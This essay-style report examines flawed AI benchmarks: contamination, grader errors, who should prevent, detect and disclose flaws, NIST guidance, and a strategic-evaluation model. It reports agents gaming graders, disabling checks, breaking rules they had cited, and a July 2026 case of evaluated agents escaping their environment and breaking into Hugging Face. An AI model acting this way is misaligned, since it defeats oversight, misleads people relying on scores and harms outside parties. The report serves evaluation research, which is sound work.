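In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a general rule. The publisher of a score would have to report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part. The rule would also apply to internal benchmarks.

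Outsiders can find scoring errors in evaluations of customer-service agents when the records are available. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) checked two carefully maintained leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, using only published files. On one set of airline tasks, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, and the leaderboard recorded those attempts as failures. Grading them under the benchmark's own rule closed the gap and did not require rerunning either agent.

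Liu also found that HAL's cost figures counted some model calls twice. In one case, newer software misread four files when regrading old transcripts and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors that concerned HAL. None of these faults involved contamination or cheating, and a reader who saw only the final scores would have had no reason to suspect them.

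Audit trails take work to produce. Reuel and colleagues note that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work already done for system cards, and that such documentation has rarely been widely adopted. They prefer to extract the information automatically from existing records, though this can't recover a check that nobody wrote down.

Some of the most useful disclosures would take very little work. Liu recommends stating what fraction of attempts the grader scored, which would have exposed the airline error at once. Anthropic must already have compared its models without the flagged SWE-bench problems, since it reports that the lead held, so publishing the adjusted scores would have taken little further work. A full human review takes much more. OpenAI's audits needed five or six engineers per task, and it would be wasteful for every evaluator to repeat that work when one audit can serve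 everyone who uses the benchmark.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Developers regard their training data as commercially sensitive, which is why Zhang and colleagues would accept overlap figures in place of the data. An audit trail can also damage the benchmark it describes. A list of the unstated details that each test requires would help people interpret old scores, but it would give future models the answers to the unfair parts of the test. Transcripts of successful runs contain complete solutions. Publishing the full trail would do less harm to SWE-bench, whose fixes are already public, than to a private benchmark, which is useful because it is secret. The designer of a private test could instead publish totals, such as the number of faulty tasks and the score without them, and let an outside auditor read the rest.

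## Who should prevent, detect and disclose flaws

An audit trail can record only the checks that somebody has made. For every flaw, someone must be assigned the duties of preventing it, detecting it if prevention fails, and disclosing it to the people who rely on the score. Common grounds for giving a party one of these duties are that it controls whatever went wrong, knows things that others can't find out, or benefits from the score.

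The people who control an evaluation environment are the natural ones to prevent flaws in it, because others cannot make the necessary changes, and those who know enough to recognize flaws are the natural ones to detect them. If a party benefits from the evaluation, that is a good reason to make it pay for checks and publish bad results, but also a reason not to take its word for them.

### Designers can repair a test for everyone

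Wang and colleagues, who obtained near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks without solving a task, argue that benchmarks "must be secure by design". They observe that agents tend to take the easiest route to a high score, whether by solving the task or exploiting the grader. A designer who leaves an easy exploit open should therefore expect some model to use it.

Repairing a flaw also takes the designer less work than detecting it takes everyone else. If 20 evaluators each test ten models on a benchmark of 500 tasks, they produce 100,000 transcripts, and someone has to check all of them for the same flaw. Wang and colleagues add that automatic detectors often miss hacks. An evaluator could repair a private copy of the benchmark, but would then be using a slightly different test from everyone else. Only the designer can issue a correction that all evaluators are likely to adopt.

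Designers might answer that they lack time for security work. Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can audit every new benchmark by hand, since new ones appear every month. But BenchJack runs on an ordinary coding agent with little supervision, which weakens this excuse.

A better answer is that designers cannot foresee what later models will be able to do. Angulo and colleagues argue that benchmarks become less valid as agents improve, regardless of how the benchmarks were designed. For example, encrypting BrowseComp's answers worked until a model could identify the test and decrypt them. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a general decline is lopsided, because only agents leave a record that could show them obtaining an answer.

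Designers also lose control of a benchmark once others have downloaded it. They cannot make an evaluator replace an old container or turn off network access, and they cannot remove anything from a developer's training data.

Benchmark creators have a duty to prevent flaws for as long as people use the benchmark, and someone has to pay for that work. A university group gains little when a model does well on its test, while the model's developer may win customers. It would therefore be fair for developers to pay for some of the upkeep, as long as they don't get the private answers in return, as OpenAI did for most of FrontierMath.

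### Developers decide what a model learns

Developers bear responsibility more often than anyone else, judging by who has control, who has knowledge and who benefits. Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data for test items and remove them. Developers also decide which behaviour to reward in training, and models from different developers behave very differently in the same environment. Developers profit from the results because buyers and investors use benchmark scores to choose between models.

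OpenAI accepts much of this. In its February 2026 account of SWE-bench Verified, it recommends that developers filter strictly by canary strings and run extra contamination tests when a benchmark draws on public material. It also asks benchmark designers to take more care over how they post their tests, for instance by protecting them with a password. OpenAI adds that SWE-bench Verified and its source projects are so widely used and discussed that developers have difficulty avoiding contamination.

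That defence is partly valid, because a developer that excluded all public code containing the fixes, just to protect one test, would probably end up with a worse programming model. But it doesn't justify failing to disclose the contamination, because a developer that cannot keep the material out can still estimate how much got in and publish the estimate beside the score.

This duty has limits, however. An uncontaminated training set does not help a model whose correct code fails a faulty test. Developers also have a conflict of interest. A company that finds that contamination raised its best score harms itself by admitting it, and outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that it found none.

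OpenAI's preferred remedy is more privately written tests, such as its own benchmark GDPVal, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This reduces the risk of a leak, but a developer that commissions a private test also becomes its designer. If it then runs the test and publishes the score, one organisation has all the control over the test and most of the knowledge about it, and also benefits from the score.

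### Evaluators know what happened in the run

Angulo and colleagues argue that whoever runs the test and publishes the score should bear more of the burden. Training contamination depends on the benchmark and the training data, so one assessment can serve for later uses of the same model. But an answer that the model finds during the test affects only that run. If two evaluators test the same model, one offline and the other with a web browser, only the second score could rest on answers copied from the web. The benchmark's designer cannot certify in advance that this won't happen, so evaluators have to provide the evidence with each score.

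The evaluator controls the network settings and holds the transcripts, which are both reasons to make it responsible for preventing, detecting and disclosing flaws. Whoever publishes a score also implicitly claims that it measures what readers will take it to measure, so it seems reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence.

CAISI asks evaluators to state exactly the rules they intend to enforce and to check that models obeyed them. It also encourages evaluators to share transcripts. An evaluator with a private test can release transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least publish the settings and explain how it reviewed the runs.

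The main objection is that evaluators lack much of the information. For a closed model, they can often report only "unknown" about training contamination. They also depend on designers for the solutions that make transcript review more reliable. An agent that breaks out of its environment may alter the transcript, as happened in July 2026. Even an evaluator that does everything right will have gaps in its report, and its duty is to say where they are.

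The arrangement is weakest when the developer is also the evaluator, which is common at a model's launch. The person best placed to disclose a problem then works for the company the disclosure would harm. System cards rarely include the details an outsider would need to check the score.

### Common rules and the unfinished NIST draft

Even a conscientious evaluator has a reason to wait for others to act. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor removed the version history and most internet access. If one developer tested its model under those conditions and an equally good rival did not, the careful developer could appear far behind. The same could happen to a developer that is alone in deducting passes obtained by cheating, so somebody has to set the conditions for everyone.

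Leaderboard operators can set common rules because they decide which scores to list. Terminal-Bench, for example, accepts passing trials only if they come with transcripts. CAISI wants evaluation designers to help by specifying which tools a model should have and which rules the instructions should contain. If the specification is public, other researchers can propose changes when they discover a new loophole. But if a leaderboard's rules allow too much, its scores will be consistently misleading.

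Public bodies can set rules that cover many benchmarks at once. On 30 January 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems, including developers, independent evaluators and companies that deploy models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

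Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends evaluators write down what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or by proxy, and how they will use the result. The draft also recommends that they report statistical uncertainty and avoid claims beyond what the test covers. According to Smith, CAISI treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice because it can give the model access to answers.

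Public comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March. In early December, NIST's news page for the centre listed no final version, but it did list a newer draft on measuring the extra ability that AI gives people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) already refers readers to the AI 800-2 draft, among other guides, for tests of agents, which its own best-practice document does not cover.

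CAISI cannot make anyone follow this guidance. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and running tests. The centre's new name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. "SI agents" in recent US government documents are therefore ordinary AI agents.

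NIST is also starting to evaluate models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST planned to start in summer 2026 with a few models and tasks, and warned against reading too much into early results. An agency that sells no models is a more neutral judge than a developer, but entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay out.

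NIST has not settled the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users either. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about AI failures and attacks in general, lists clarifying them as future work.

### Four cases

The best division of duties depends on the flaw. The table assigns each duty to the party for which the case is strongest, with the main reason in brackets.

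| Case | Prevent | Detect | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked test set | Designer posts it with care; developer filters its training data (control) | Developer searches the data; outsiders probe the model (knowledge) | Developer, beside every affected score (knowledge, benefit) |
| An answer left in version history | Designer cleans the environment; evaluator replaces old copies (control) | Designer audits before release; evaluator reads transcripts (knowledge) | Designer warns all users; evaluator corrects its scores (knowledge) |
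| An answer found online | Evaluator limits network access (control) | Evaluator reads transcripts (knowledge) | Evaluator, with the number of affected runs (knowledge, benefit if it is also the developer) |
| A faulty test | Designer reviews and repairs the task (control) | Designer, or anyone who studies strong attempts (knowledge) | Finder tells the designer, who publishes a correction; evaluators mark old scores (knowledge) |

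The developer's responsibility is greatest in the case of the leaked test set, but someone else may have contributed to the mistake. Soofi S's developers should have checked their training data against GPQA, and whoever posted GPQA's questions on Hugging Face could have changed the misleading label.

For flaws involving version history, disclosure by the designer matters almost as much as the repair, because the designer can't update copies that other people have already made, such as the old SWE-bench containers. Evaluators that use those copies become responsible for fixing them once they know about the flaw. An evaluator that has never heard of the flaw is less to blame than one that ignores a public warning.

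Evaluators are mostly responsible for dealing with answers that agents can find online, even though someone else posted them. Cybench's tasks came from competitions, and its designers could not have erased every participant's write-up. The designers can still specify whether agents should have web access, since two careful evaluators may otherwise choose differently.

With faulty tests, more than with other flaws, the party that can fix the problem may not be the one that knows about it. The benchmark's designer can change the test, but a developer with a strong new model may be the first to notice that it rejects correct work. The developer also has an interest in raising its own score, and if it studies only its model's failures, it will mostly find faults whose repair would do that. A developer that audits a benchmark should therefore examine passes as well as failures, and send its verdict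 on every task to the designer. The leaderboard operator can then regrade all the models together, so that no developer gains by being the only one to apply a correction.

### A fault in the model or only in the test

If an agent finds the answer to a task in a file that the designer forgot to delete, and copies it, one view is that only the test is at fault. CAISI's definition of cheating partly fits this view, because it leaves out the model's intent.

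Some shortcuts are good practice outside a test. A programmer who has trouble with a software package ought to check whether a newer version has fixed the bug, and an employer would not want to pay for a day's work that a two-minute search could have saved. An agent that looks up the fix on SWE-bench spoils the measurement, but a user might want it to do the same thing at work.

The opposing view is that the conduct is a defect in the model that users will also encounter. Users' tasks have loopholes too, because tests miss cases and instructions leave things out. A model that passes a benchmark task by disabling an internal check may do the same to a company's software, where nobody reads the transcript. Wang and colleagues warn that models which learn to game evaluations can use the same strategy in other settings. CAISI also considers such conduct important for users, although its definition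 does not address the question.

Other US guidance counts some of this conduct as a failure of control even when people made it possible. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers AI agents during training and evaluation. It defines a control incident as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. Like CAISI's, the definition leaves out the agent's motive, but it requires a significant action, so copying a leftover answer inside a container might not qualify.

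A useful question is whether a user who read the transcript would object. Few would object if the agent copied a fix from a newer version and the instructions didn't forbid it, but most would if it disabled a check, edited the tests or faked the output. A model that breaks an explicit rule is at fault even if the act would otherwise be harmless, because the user can no longer rely on it to follow instructions. By this standard, a copied fix often shows a fault only in the test. In some runs of Dreadnode's experiment, however, a model referred to a rule and then broke it, which is a fault in the model even if the task was badly designed.

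A benchmark designer who closes a loophole makes the score more accurate, but only the model's developer can change how the model behaves. If every benchmark were secure, evaluators also couldn't tell from a high score whether the model would have cheated given the chance. To find out, they would have to plant shortcuts on purpose and report the result separately from ability.

### Agents that left the test

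In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because OpenAI had relaxed the safety settings for the test, Angulo and colleagues treat the event as proof that isolation can fail against a capable system, but not as evidence of how often it does.

Accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI first said that they had reached an answer key. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI and METR agree that the agents also obtained answers by another route in the same runs. The difference in motive doesn't matter to Hugging Face, but it affects how the fault is classified, since stealing answers would be contamination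 and going after the scorer would be grader gaming.

Most flawed evaluations harm the people who rely on the score, but this one harmed a company that had no part in the test. Responsibility is also easier to assign in this case, because OpenAI trained the models, chose the safety settings, ran the test and held the logs. The task designer, whoever that was, had no say over any of that.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state alleges the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, has called the break-in a "warning shot", which implies that it had not fully appreciated the danger.

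In October, three months after the break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA advised organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their environments. Their ten practices give all three duties to whoever trains or tests the agents:

- **Prevent.** Give agents only the access they need, limit their contact with each other and with outside networks, and test the controls before relying on them.
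- **Detect.** Watch for unexpected activity, secure the monitoring systems themselves, and give outsiders a way to report problems.
- **Disclose.** Work with the affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

The practices are voluntary, and they came too late to show what OpenAI should have known in July. However, many of them restate older rules of computer security, such as limiting access to what a task requires.

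### Making real improvement the best strategy

Lawsuits and disclosure rules try to deter bad conduct. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Truong, Wang and colleagues instead study how a test could reward good conduct. They address a narrower problem than cheating. In their model, the developer does improve at whatever the test measures but has no reason to improve at anything else.

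The model has two players, an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants AI models to be good at everything people need, so its payoff from a model θ is

*u*(θ) = Σ *μ*(*f*) × *f*(θ).

Here *f* is any measure of performance, from a single question to a whole benchmark. The model's score on *f* is *f*(θ), and *μ*(*f*) is the share of people's needs that *f* represents. The developer's payoff is the published score.

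Neither player knows every measure that matters. The developer may have private benchmarks that cover needs the evaluator has not considered, but it does not know exactly what the evaluator can test. The evaluator moves first by announcing how it will choose the measures and calculate the score. The developer then trains its model, and finally the evaluator runs the test and publishes the result.

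If the evaluator always uses the same published measures, the developer gains nothing by working on other skills. Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed test that leaves something out will, for some set of needs, produce a worse model than society could have had. Not every fixed test does harm, however. If practice at coding also made a model better at translation, a test of coding alone might be good enough.

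Now suppose the evaluator picks one measure at random and keeps the full list secret. The developer's best response is to maximise its average score, weighting each measure by the probability that it will be picked. If those probabilities match people's needs, the developer maximises what the evaluator wants.

For example, say people need coding and translation equally, but the evaluator has only a coding test. The developer divides its effort between the two skills. Its score on each is 100 times the square root of the share of effort it spends there, so returns diminish.

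| What the developer expects | Effort on coding | Coding score | Translation score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for certain | 100% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| An 80% chance of coding | 94% | 97 | 24 | 61 |
| An equal chance of either | 50% | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The evaluator does best in the bottom row, even though it cannot test translation. Secrecy works here because the developer overestimates the evaluator. If the developer knew that the evaluator had only a coding test, choosing at random would achieve nothing.

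Truong and colleagues also limit how much can go wrong when the developer's expectations are off:

loss to the evaluator ≤ 4*B* × TV.

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one measure. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between people's needs and the developer's expectations. In the middle row, TV is (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 0.3. The formula then gives an upper limit of 120 points on the loss, while the actual loss is about 10. Since no loss can exceed *B*, the formula is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

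A single random measure also makes for a noisy leaderboard. If a model's scores vary between measures with a standard deviation of 20 points, a score based on one measure has that much noise, and averaging 25 measures from a large pool reduces it to about 4. But each measure that the evaluator reveals teaches the developer what to expect next time. Once the developer has seen *m* draws from a world of *N* possible measures, the limit on the loss is

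4*B* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *N*).

With 1,000 measures and ten draws a week, the limit is 36% of *B* after ten weeks. From week 34 the limit exceeds *B* and no longer guarantees anything. It is only an upper limit, so the damage may grow more slowly. It also assumes that the developer starts with accurate expectations and gives them as much weight as *N* observed draws. A less confident developer would learn faster.

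In the example, a developer that saw coding come up every week would move from the bottom row of the table towards the top. New coding questions would not stop this, because the developer is learning which skills the evaluator tests, not memorising items. The evaluator has to add new kinds of measure, using outside feedback to find out what it has missed. Truong and colleagues report that if the evaluator keeps doing this, the developer's interests can realign with society's in the long run.

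The model assumes that the evaluator acts in the public interest and that the developer cannot see the hidden measures. Neither assumption holds when a company writes and runs its own test. A developer that owns a test someone else wrote, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, may also know the hidden measures already. The strategy therefore requires an independent evaluator.

It also puts two of that evaluator's duties in conflict. Outsiders need to see tasks and transcripts to find faulty tests and copied answers, but developers can learn what to train for from the same material. Publishing only retired tasks would reduce the problem but not remove it, because in this model developers learn from past tests.
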